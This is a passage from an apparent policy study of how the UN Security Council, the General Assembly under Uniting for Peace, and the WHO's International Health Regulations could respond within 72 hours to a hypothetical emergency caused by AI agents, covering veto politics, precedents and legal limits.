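Because there is no reliable way around the veto, the permanent members' views matter a great deal. The fullest recent evidence is the Council's briefing of 23 September 2026. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the four invited speakers' proposals. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for rapid reporting and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, common tests for dangerous models and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging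 Face suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. Stanciuc reports that Bengio also called for licensing the most advanced AI. None of these proposals would give the Council the power to switch off a model.

Even so, the United States opposed the general direction. Besides warning against a drift toward global governance, Kratsios said that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would refuse any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). These statements are about lasting institutions, not a three-day order, but an American diplomat with no time to ask for new instructions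 would probably start from them.

China argued for shared governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight. In the Council's debate of 24 November, Fu said the UN should be the main channel for governing technology, but he opposed interference in states' internal affairs and too broad a concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). China could use almost the same words to justify a veto that protected a Chinese company. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), reports that Fu also said that the more urgent a situation is, the more governments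 should stay calm and leave enough time for diplomacy.

Russia doubts that the Council is the right place to deal with AI. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, told the September briefing that Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to impose their own approach, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Repkin wanted cyberattacks that use AI to go to a specialized UN forum where states decide by consensus. He also said that states should choose their own forms of human control over AI, such as timely intervention and deactivation. Russia therefore accepts switching systems off in principle but wants each government to decide when. It does work on AI elsewhere in the UN. In November, an Assembly committee approved a Russian-drafted resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions,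 over Western opposition, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

France and Britain are much more favourable. France called the September meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the international community must now regulate AI, which he compared with nuclear technology. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the Council has a role because AI can help people plan cyber, biological or chemical attacks. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that AI companies could not be left to prevent a disaster alone, and promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

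The earlier meetings show how much these positions can change. Britain convened the first in July 2023, when China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened the second in December 2024. By the third, in September 2025, it had a new president, and Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, noted that the US tone had changed in less than a year. Russia's position hardly changed. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Russia's existing worry that the Council would pre-empt other UN forums.

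The subject has also changed, from peacekeeping, disinformation, weapons and the digital divide in the 2025 debate to losing control of AI in the September 2026 briefing. The debate of 24 November 2026 was broad again, covering conflict resolution in general. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres said there that the Council had a "special duty" to keep competition over technology from destabilizing the world. Six days earlier, a new informal expert group of Council members on technology had met for the first time, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could give ambassadors somebody to call in an emergency, though it has no effect on how they vote.

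### Who would veto which order?

A permanent member might object to one of the five orders and accept another. The table is an estimate based on the interests at stake and the statements above.

| Order | Likely objector | Reason | Wording that might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | State A; both accusers in Variant 3 | Logs and model copies may expose commercial or military secrets | Keep the evidence in place and decide later who may see it |
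| Suspend accounts | Probably nobody, if the list is short | Providers already close accounts that break their rules | Name the accounts and set an end date |
| Cut off servers | China or Russia | The Council would be giving orders about national networks | Name the machines and let the host governments disconnect them |
| Withdraw the model | State A | The company loses its product and the country may lose its technical lead | Stop the agents but leave other uses running |
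| Warn affected states | State A, if the warning names it | Blame and claims for compensation | Describe the danger without naming a culprit |

Of the five orders, state A is most likely to veto the one to withdraw the model. The drafters could put that order in a separate resolution so that vetoing it would not block the other four. Those four would slow the agents but might not end the emergency, because a company that keeps running the model can give it new accounts and rent new machines.

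The rivals' votes are hard to predict. If state A were China, the United States would want the agents stopped, but it might prefer to act alone or use its direct channel with Beijing, because voting for a Council order would create a precedent for international control of AI. If state A were the United States, China could safely support the order, since an American veto would stop it. China's yes vote would therefore be little evidence of how it would treat an order against its own companies.

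### Would a crisis change their minds?

Many people expect a serious enough disaster to make governments drop their objections, and analysts at Chatham House have argued that a crisis could produce agreement on AI. Some evidence supports this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373 unanimously. Russia and China had vetoed three drafts on Syria by the summer of 2012, but in September 2013, five weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus, they joined a unanimous vote that required Syria to give up its chemical weapons. By then the United States had threatened air strikes and agreed on a plan with Russia.

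The counterexamples are at least as strong. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) counts 264 vetoed proposals up to 18 September 2025. The last two, both on the Middle East, each had fourteen votes in favour and only the United States against. The war in Gaza had by then killed tens of thousands of people. The 11 September edition of Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the Council was preparing its first formal statement on terrorism in five years, and that even this required tense talks, partly over the wording on new technology.

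Neither al-Qaeda, which carried out the 2001 attacks, nor the Ebola virus had a protector among the permanent members. A crisis seems to make permanent members less willing to veto when none of them has to give up much. But in Variants 2 and 3, the orders are aimed at a permanent member's own company. The incidents of 2026 also offer a little evidence about AI itself, because the United States still rejected new global governance after them. Their damage was modest, so this doesn't rule out a change in its position after a catastrophe. It suggests that warnings alone are not enough, and that a fast response has to begin before the worst harm is visible.

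### Variants 2 and 3

In Variant 2, the other members could hold a meeting within hours, publish the evidence and make state A explain itself in front of the hospitals' governments. Some of the five host countries might then disconnect the servers under their own laws. If the Council put the full set of orders to a vote under Chapter VII, state A would veto it. State A might accept a weaker text to avoid the embarrassment of a veto, such as one requiring the logs to be preserved and warning other states, but it would have little reason to let the Council withdraw its company's model. The Council clearly fails the blocking test here because, although it has the same legal authority as in Variant 1, it cannot use that authority against state A's will.

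Variant 3 looks worse because two hostile powers hold vetoes, though it may leave a little more room for a deal. The nearest precedent is the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014. Russia and Western governments blamed different sides. Four days later, the Council unanimously demanded that the armed groups holding the crash site leave the wreckage undisturbed and let investigators in. A year later, Russia vetoed a tribunal to try the people responsible.

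In a similar bargain over AI agents, the Council would use Article 40 to order everybody to keep the evidence and cut off the listed servers, while leaving open who released the agents. Both accusers might want that if the agents were also damaging their own hospitals. But if the vote took as long as the MH17 vote did, it would come a day too late for the test case, and the governments would still have to find the machines.

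## What can the General Assembly do after a veto?

If state A vetoes the emergency orders in Variant 2, the other governments can take them to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure lets it meet within a day. It could then recommend all five orders to every government. It could not require any government to comply, so the recommendation's value would depend on how soon it came and how many governments followed it.

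### How Uniting for Peace works

The procedure dates from the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Security Council could back a military response only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegate returned in August and began blocking further decisions, which PeaceVoice's *Overcoming the Obstacles to UN Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (2024) describes as the catalyst for the new procedure. The United States could count on a large majority in the Assembly, which then had 60 members, and proposed moving blocked cases there. The Assembly adopted resolution 377 A (V) on 3 November by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The Soviet Union called it a breach of the Charter, but in 1956 it voted to use the procedure against Britain and France.

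Under the text, in the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace*, the Assembly takes up a crisis when three conditions are met:

1. The permanent members are not unanimous.
2. For that reason, the Council fails to exercise its main responsibility, which is to maintain international peace and security.
3. There "appears to be" aggression, a breach of the peace or at least a threat to it.

A veto of the emergency orders would meet the first two conditions almost automatically. The third is slightly easier to meet than the Council's own test under Article 39, because an apparent threat is enough and the Assembly judges for itself whether there is one. The situation at the hospitals in the test case should be enough to meet this third condition.

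Under the Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly may recommend "collective measures", a term broad enough to cover disconnecting servers. It can recommend armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. AI agents with no army behind them are probably only a threat to the peace, in which case the resolution would not support bombing a data centre in state A.

If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. The Council can request one with the votes of any nine members, and state A cannot veto the request because the vote is procedural. (The 1950 text required seven votes because the Council was smaller then.) A majority of UN members, currently 97, can also request a session, but collecting their agreement takes time. On 31 March 1997, Arab governments asked for a session on Israeli building in East Jerusalem,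 and it opened on 24 April.

The Assembly does not always need an emergency session, because its regular session now runs for most of the year and governments can put forward a draft there if they find a suitable agenda item. In either setting, Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for recommendations on peace and security. Only yes and no votes count towards that majority, so each abstention slightly lowers the number of yes votes needed.

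### Five days in 2022

The Assembly last opened a new emergency special session after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion came on a Thursday, and the timetable after that was as follows:

- Friday 25 February 2022: Russia vetoes a Council draft demanding its withdrawal. Eleven members vote in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstain.
- Sunday 27 February: The Council calls an emergency special session by eleven votes to one, with the same three abstentions. Russia votes against, without effect.
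- Monday 28 February: The session opens and the speeches begin.
- Wednesday 2 March: The Assembly adopts resolution ES-11/1 by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

The Assembly voted five days after the veto and three days after the Council's request. Since 146 governments voted yes or no, 98 votes in favour would have been enough for a two-thirds majority.

This was too slow for the test case, since governments were still debating seventy-two hours after the veto. They also had advantages they would lack in an AI emergency: Russia had been massing troops for months, everyone knew it had invaded, and the main demand needed no technical annex.

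In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw "immediately, completely and unconditionally", but Russia did not withdraw. Gaston (2026) records in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* that the Assembly was still calling for a ceasefire on the fourth anniversary of the invasion.

### How fast is the Assembly usually?

The best figures come from *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations* (Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse, 2026), a study by United Nations University, the UN's research institute. It covers 46 conflicts and uses of force on which the Assembly had adopted resolutions since 1950. The Assembly acted after a veto in 26 of them and after an "imputed veto" in another eight. This is the study's term for cases where a permanent member's objections had clearly ruled out a Council resolution. The Assembly used emergency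 special sessions linked to Uniting for Peace in only 18 of the 46 situations and handled most of the others in its regular sessions.

The Assembly acted much faster in emergency sessions than in regular ones. In the 17 situations where an emergency session followed a veto, it adopted its resolution just under 17 days after the veto on average, compared with 2.2 months in regular sessions. The resolution came just over seven days after the decision to call the session, on average. Most of the dates for the quickest cases below are from Gaston and colleagues, whose table gives 4 November for Suez, although the Assembly had already called for a ceasefire there on 2 November.

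| Crisis | Veto | Assembly resolution | Days | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet intervention in Hungary | 4 November 1956 | 4 November | Less than 1 | Soviet troops crushed the uprising |
| Suez crisis | 30 October 1956 | 2 November | 3 | Britain, France and Israel withdrew, largely under American pressure |
| Congo crisis | 17 September 1960 | 20 September | 3 | The UN force already in the country stayed |
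| US invasion of Panama | 23 December 1989 | 29 December | 6 | US troops captured Panama's leader five days later |
| Siege of Aleppo, Syria | 5 December 2016 | 9 December | 4 | The Syrian government took the whole city within two weeks |
| Russian invasion of Ukraine | 25 February 2022 | 2 March | 5 | Russia continued the war |

Hungary shows that the Assembly can hear a case and vote on it within a day, but that doing so may achieve little against a permanent member whose tanks are already in the streets. Suez is the only case in the table where permanent members gave way, and the United States had more to do with that than the Assembly did, because Britain badly needed American help to defend the pound.

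These figures probably overstate the Assembly's effectiveness. The sample includes only situations in which the Assembly had adopted a resolution, so it does not show how often the Assembly did nothing. None of the situations resembled an AI emergency, in which software causes the harm and no soldiers are involved.

Governments usually wait to see what the Council does before acting in the Assembly, but they could start earlier without any drawback. The Assembly acted before the Council had either adopted a resolution or been blocked by a permanent member in only five of the 46 situations. If state A announced on the first morning that it would use its veto, governments could draft the Assembly's text while the Council was still meeting.

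### The most the Assembly has done

Two cases from the 1950s show the limits of what the Assembly can do. In the first, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War, the Assembly found in February 1951 that the Beijing government had engaged in aggression. On 18 May it recommended that all states stop sending arms, petroleum and strategic transport goods to areas under Chinese and North Korean control, and it assigned a committee to monitor the embargo. Gaston and colleagues call this "arguably the first sanctions regime", though a voluntary one.

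The United States had cut off trade with China months earlier, and its allies were mostly willing to join the embargo. The Soviet Union, which was arming China, rejected it. A similar recommendation on AI agents would probably have the same weakness. The governments most likely to disconnect servers are the ones that would have done so anyway, and the agents could keep running in any country that refused.

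The second case is Suez. In October 1956, Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Britain and France vetoed two Security Council draft resolutions. The Council then called the Assembly's first emergency special session over their objections. On 4 November, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to submit a plan within 48 hours for an international force. It set up the force's command the next day, and the first soldiers landed in Egypt on 15 November. According to the United Nations University handbook on the Assembly, this is "now considered the first UN peacekeeping operation".

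The Assembly created an armed force within a week of two vetoes. But it relied on governments to volunteer troops and on Egypt to let them in. Israel refused to have them on its side of the line. When Egypt asked the troops to leave in May 1967, they left, and the Six-Day War began within weeks. The Assembly could send a team of engineers to a host country on the same terms, but not to state A, which would refuse.

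### Why it cannot give orders

Four articles of the Charter define the Assembly's powers over peace and security. Article 10 lets it discuss and make recommendations on anything within the scope of the Charter. Article 14 lets it recommend measures for the "peaceful adjustment" of a situation. Article 11 deals specifically with peace and security, and its second paragraph requires the Assembly to refer to the Security Council any question on which "action" is necessary. Article 12 prohibits the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks for them.

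In two advisory opinions that the Assembly requested, the International Court of Justice rejected a strict reading of the last two articles. That reading would leave the Assembly able to do little in a crisis.

The 1962 opinion, *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*, arose because the Soviet Union refused to pay for the UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo, and France refused to pay for the one in the Congo. The Soviet Union argued that only the Council could create such forces. The Court disagreed by nine votes to five, noting that the Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, not sole responsibility. It concluded that "action" in Article 11 means "coercive or enforcement action", which only the Council can order. If the word covered all practical measures, the Assembly could do nothing except talk. The force in Egypt was not coercive, because Egypt had consented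 to it, so the Assembly had been entitled to create it.

The Court addressed Article 12 in its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel argued that the Assembly had no right to request the opinion while the Council was dealing with the Middle East. The Court replied that the two bodies had for years considered the same matters in parallel, and that this "accepted practice" was consistent with the Charter. It also found that the conditions of Uniting for Peace had been met. In Variant 2, state A therefore could not stop the Assembly from acting by leaving the agents on the Council's agenda and calling for more consultations.

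Neither opinion gives the Assembly the power to issue binding orders. Cutting off servers against the will of their owners, or of the government that protects them, is coercive by almost any definition, so the Assembly can recommend it but only the Security Council can require it.

### What a recommendation can still do

A resolution probably helps most by giving governments political cover. A small country that hosts some of the rented servers may want to disconnect them but fear retaliation from state A, on which it may depend for trade, security or its own cloud services. It is easier to act as one of 120 governments following a UN resolution than to act alone. Officials everywhere also learn from the resolution that the threat is real and what other governments want them to do about it.

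A General Assembly recommendation gives states less legal protection than a binding Security Council decision. Article 103, which puts duties under the Charter ahead of trade treaties, does not apply, because a recommendation creates no duty. Britain's United Nations Act and the United States' UN Participation Act would not apply either, because they cover Security Council measures under Article 41. The host government would need some other law to compel a server owner, and might have to defend its action under the separate rules on lawful countermeasures.

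The Myanmar case shows how governments tend to respond. The army seized power on 1 February 2021, but the Assembly did not call on all states to prevent the flow of arms into the country until 18 June. Gaston and colleagues attribute the delay to hopes that the Council or the regional organization, ASEAN, would deal with the crisis first. Russia and China abstained in the vote, and companies in both countries kept supplying the army.

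Money is the main exception to the rule that the Assembly cannot bind states. Under Article 17, it approves the UN's budget and divides the cost among the members, who are obliged to pay. It could use this power to fund a team of AI investigators without asking the Council. But France and the Soviet Union refused to pay even after the *Certain Expenses* opinion. Under Article 19, the Soviet Union should have lost its vote in the Assembly. To avoid a confrontation, the Assembly went through most of its 1964 session without holding formal votes, and in 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty. The UN is also very short of cash at present, which would make a new team harder to fund.

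The Assembly can also investigate against a government's wishes, as long as the investigators stay off its territory. In December 2016, after repeated vetoes on Syria, it created a body to collect evidence of crimes there for future trials. The investigators worked from Geneva and did not need the Syrian government's permission. A similar body for AI could gather records from the victims, the cloud companies and the host governments, which might settle a dispute such as the one in Variant 3. It could not force the company in state A to hand over its logs. The Syria body had no head until more than six months after the vote, so an investigation in the first 72 hours would need people already in place.

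Finally, the Assembly can press the Council to act. It did so over apartheid South Africa for decades, and United Nations University describes the Assembly's work on South Africa and Namibia in the 1980s as pressure for real enforcement. Such pressure sometimes succeeds, but slowly: the Assembly first recommended sanctions against South Africa in 1962, and the Council did not impose a mandatory arms embargo until 1977.

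### Does Uniting for Peace add anything?

Some lawyers think the procedure gives the Assembly considerable power. *Overcoming the Veto to Save Lives* (2018), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that the 1950 resolution asks governments to keep troops available for UN service. On this reading, the Assembly could recommend military action beyond helping a country defend itself. The article cites Suez as evidence. During the Syrian civil war, the Global Observatory, a website of the International Peace Institute, made the more limited claim that the Assembly could recommend sanctions and other coercive measures, though it probably could not find the majority to recommend force.

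Larry Johnson, a former senior UN lawyer, is more sceptical about the 1950 resolution. In *Uniting for Peace*, Johnson (2014) agrees that the Assembly can respond when a veto blocks the Council, but argues that this power comes from the Charter and would exist without the resolution. Gaston and colleagues largely agree on the law but add that an emergency session brings political momentum, a claim their figures on speed seem to support.

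The sceptics have the better legal argument. The Assembly cannot use a resolution to give itself powers that the Charter does not, and Suez is weak evidence for a right to recommend force because the troops came with Egypt's consent. The claim that the Assembly can recommend sanctions is sounder, since it did so over Korea and has done so several times since. That claim is the one that matters for an AI emergency, because cutting off accounts and servers is much closer to an embargo than to a war.

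### The veto initiative

On 26 April 2022, two months after the veto on Ukraine, the Assembly adopted a second response, resolution 76/262, known as the veto initiative. The resolution requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the situation, unless it is already holding an emergency special session on the same matter. The meeting needs no request or vote, so a permanent member that casts a veto faces a public debate about it.

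Ten working days is at least twelve calendar days, and usually two weeks. After the United States vetoed a draft on Gaza on 18 September 2025, the Council sent the Assembly its report on 23 September and the Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, according to the United Nations' *Summary of the 15th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). The resolution invites the Council to submit its report at least 72 hours before the debate, so this notice period alone could take as long as the whole response in the test case.

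The debates also tend to end without a decision. In April 2026, the Assembly discussed China and Russia's veto of a draft resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the Assembly's president called this the 21st meeting under the initiative and encouraged governments to propose resolutions. Gaston found that neither this debate nor the one on Gaza in October 2025 led to a resolution.

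The debate of 1 October 2026 concerned Iran. Almost a year after the UN sanctions on Iran returned automatically, The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported that the committee overseeing them had no chair and no panel of experts. China and Russia then vetoed a proposal on the panel. An automatic trigger, set up in advance to get around the veto, can therefore bring a measure into force and still leave it without the staff to make it work. A similar trigger for AI would have to provide the investigators and their budget from the start.

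Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that in the debate, China defended its vote and blamed the United States for leaving the 2015 nuclear agreement, while the European Union said no country should prevent the Council from functioning. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, conceded that the initiative "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council. He was to send the Council a summary.

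On 30 October, another Russian veto ended the UN's 35-year-old peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara. The Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November. Gaston (2026) argues in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could continue the mission's most important work under its own powers, as it has done with other operations. The mission was already closing down when she wrote this on 17 November.

The Assembly doesn't seem to have opened a new emergency special session in 2026. The session on Ukraine resumed in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while the one on Palestine, open since 1997, did not meet during the Assembly's year to September. Gaston lists the American military intervention in Venezuela, in which US forces seized the president, among several crises that the Assembly did not take up. Governments appear reluctant to use the procedure against a powerful state unless the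 case is as clear as it was for Ukraine. The evidence against a group of AI agents may be much harder to follow.

### Variant 2

Suppose state A casts its veto 24 hours after an affected government identifies the company and the servers. Nine Council members could call an emergency special session that evening, and the Assembly could meet on the second day. If the sponsors had a text ready and most governments agreed to skip their speeches, the Assembly could vote that night, as it did over Hungary. An urgent case would more typically reach a vote between the fourth and sixth days.

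State A could not block the resolution alone, because that would take more than a third of the votes cast. Even the United States often falls far short of that. In October 2026, only Argentina and Israel joined the United States in voting against a declaration on pandemics, while 153 countries voted in favour, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). But objections from the United States and a few other countries had helped to delay the vote from 25 September to 12 October. In a fast AI emergency, a delay of two days would be enough to make the resolution too late to help.

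The Assembly could legally recommend all five orders. The warning would work best, since every government would hear it at once. Host governments that already wanted to act could preserve evidence, lock accounts and disconnect servers if their own laws allowed it. But only state A can make the company withdraw the model, and state A has just voted against that order.

Abstentions don't stop the General Assembly from adopting a resolution, but governments that abstain may not act on it. The 35 governments that abstained on a 2022 General Assembly resolution on Ukraine included China and India, which both have many data centres. If even one of the five host countries abstained and left its servers running, it would break no law, and the agents could keep operating from there.

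The Assembly therefore passes the blocking test, which the Council fails in Variant 2, but fails the test of binding force. It would probably also miss the 72-hour deadline, and it would reach the company in state A only if that state's government changed its mind. The Assembly could reduce the delay by adopting a model text on AI emergencies in advance, with the five orders already drafted, and no permanent member could veto it. Individual countries could also pass laws allowing a minister to order a server disconnected once the Assembly recommends it. The orders would then bind companies in those countries, though not in state A.

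## What powers do the international health emergency rules give?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can raise an alarm more easily than the Security Council or the General Assembly. Its Director-General can declare an international emergency without a vote by governments, and almost every state is legally required to report dangerous outbreaks. But after the declaration, the WHO mostly gives governments advice.

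### How silence binds a state

The International Health Regulations rest on two articles of the WHO's constitution, a 1946 treaty. Under Article 21, the World Health Assembly, where each WHO member has one vote, can adopt regulations on five technical subjects, including quarantine and the purity of medicines. Under Article 22, these regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation before a deadline.

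An ordinary treaty binds only the governments that join it, but regulations adopted under Article 22 bind a member state even if it does nothing. The Assembly can legally adopt regulations by a simple majority, although members have preferred consensus. Governments adopted the first version of the Regulations in 1951 and rewrote it in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, to cover disease threats of every kind instead of just a short list. By December 2025, the Regulations had 197 parties, four more than the UN has members.

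A government can exempt itself from a new rule but can't veto it for everybody else. It has only ten months from the official notice to reject an amendment. That deadline would be useful for AI because governments would have to accept or refuse the emergency rules before they knew whose company would be in trouble. But state A might still refuse them in time, which counts as blocking under the fifth test.

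The World Health Assembly could not use Article 21 to regulate AI agents, because AI agents fall outside the article's five subjects. A new AI organization could use the same method if its founding treaty had a similar clause, but states would first have to ratify that treaty in the ordinary way.

### From a suspicious illness to a global alert

An alert normally starts with a doctor or a local health office. When a report of an urgent event reaches the national level, officials should be able to assess it within 48 hours. They use a decision tool in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) reproduces. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza always goes to the WHO. For other events, officials answer four questions:

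1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers oblige the state to notify the WHO. The threshold is deliberately low. Officials can answer "yes" to the fourth question merely because foreign journalists are asking about the event, and they don't need to know what is making people ill.

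The state then has 24 hours from its assessment to notify the WHO through its national focal point, an office that the WHO must be able to reach at any hour. The WHO has a matching contact point, and both sides confirm their contact details every year. A similar network for AI might have sped up OpenAI's warning to Australia. But the two deadlines add up to 72 hours, so a government could obey the rules and still use up the test case's entire time limit before telling the WHO anything.

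The WHO can follow up on press reports or information from other countries without waiting for a notification, by asking the state concerned to verify them. The state must reply within 24 hours and provide whatever public health information it has. If the state turns down the WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, the WHO "should" share what it knows with other governments. Recent changes to the text replaced "may" with "should", as marked in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). WHO staff still cannot enter a country to investigate without its consent.

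A public health emergency of international concern is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. If the Director-General thinks an event qualifies, the next step is to consult the affected state. If the Director-General and the state cannot agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee. The Director-General picks its members from a list of experts, and they should include at least one person nominated by the affected state. That state can present its case but cannot ask to postpone the meeting. The committee can meet by video.

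The committee advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision. The current Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, almost always follows the committee's advice, as previous Directors-General did. The exception came in July 2022, when he declared an emergency over mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, although nine of the fifteen members who gave a view opposed doing so.

After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which can cover travellers, cargo, vehicles and goods. The Director-General may advise states to quarantine people, refuse them entry or destroy contaminated goods. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

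| Step | Who acts | Time limit | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the event | Affected state | 48 hours | Duty |
| Notify the WHO | Affected state | 24 hours after the assessment | Duty |
| Answer a request to verify reports | Affected state | 24 hours | Duty |
| Accept outside investigators | Affected state | None | Voluntary |
| Advise on the declaration | Emergency Committee | None | Advice to the Director-General |
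| Declare an emergency | Director-General | None | Decision that no state can veto |
| Follow temporary recommendations | All states | Three months, renewable | Advice |
| Report stricter measures that disrupt traffic | Any state that takes them | 48 hours | Duty, unless the WHO recommended them |

The last duty comes from Article 43, which lets a state go further than the WHO advises if it bases its measures on science and disrupts traffic no more than it reasonably needs to. If it turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must give the WHO its reasons. The WHO can then ask it to reconsider. The state faces no penalty for refusing, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if the states involved have accepted it.

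### What changed in 2025

In January 2022, the United States proposed a large package of amendments to fix weaknesses that COVID-19 had exposed. Other governments followed with more than 300 proposals. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025.

The best-known addition is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The Director-General can declare one only if the event is already a public health emergency of international concern, a communicable disease is causing it, and four further conditions hold:

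- The disease is spreading widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is overwhelming health systems there, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The new level sends a stronger signal, but it gives the Director-General no power to order anything and does not shorten any deadlines. Other amendments require each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and require the WHO to help countries obtain medicines and vaccines in an emergency. A new committee of all the parties will oversee how states carry out the rules, but it must be "non-punitive".

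One of the rejected proposals would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definitions of the WHO's temporary and standing recommendations. This might not have made the recommendations binding, since other articles also treat them as optional, but it would have opened their legal status to dispute. The Assembly kept the word in both definitions. Even after a pandemic that had killed millions of people, governments did not want an international official to be able to give them orders.

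Eleven states rejected even the milder amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them said that their parliaments had to approve the changes first and that they would then withdraw their rejections. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have rejected the amendments for political reasons. The other four permanent members of the Security Council let the amendments take effect.

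The US government announced its decision in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), one day before the deadline. Its statement, quoted in The Washington Stand's *Trump Administration Rejects 'Ill-Advised' WHO Pandemic Regs* (2025), claimed that the amendments "would give the WHO the ability to order global lockdowns". They do not, because temporary recommendations are still non-binding advice. Fears of censorship have slightly more basis, since states must now build the capacity to address "misinformation and disinformation" during outbreaks. Switzerland accepted the amendments but entered a reservation on that point.

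### Is the United States still bound?

The US government announced on 22 January 2026, in the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), that it had completed its withdrawal from the WHO. The WHO says the withdrawal isn't complete because the United States owes $278 million in membership dues, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*.

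The WHO's constitution does not provide for withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice if it had paid its dues. The WHO did not accept the attempted withdrawals of seven Soviet-bloc countries in 1949 and 1950, and treated them as inactive members until they came back. Just Security, a website on law and policy, noted that the depositary of the WHO's constitution still listed the United States as a party. In May 2026, a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed to suspend US voting rights from May 2027 if the country's debt remained unpaid. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that the WHO still considers the country a member (*World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*, 2026).

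Argentina has also said that it is leaving, though it had not reserved a right to do so. The Assembly took note of Argentina's letter and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to the WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* reports that the Trump administration no longer considers the country bound by the Regulations at all. If the WHO is right, the United States still has to follow the 2005 rules without the 2024 amendments, but in practice no one can make it send a notification. An AI agreement that used the same method would have the same problem, because a government that missed the deadline for opting out could still leave the organization.

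The Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025, is not yet in force. Governments cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies make with them. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. In July 2026, a WHO (2026) news item said that the annex needed more work, and the WHO's *Ninth meeting of the Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) lists another round of talks from 2 to 13 November. The agreement would not let the WHO order lockdowns or vaccinations either, because its text expressly rules this out.

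### How well does the alarm work?

The first month of COVID-19 is the most important test so far:

- 31 December 2019: The health authority in Wuhan, China, publishes a notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, and the WHO's China office finds it online.
- 1 January 2020: The WHO asks China to verify the reports. China provides information on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit.
- 13 January: Thailand confirms the first case outside China.
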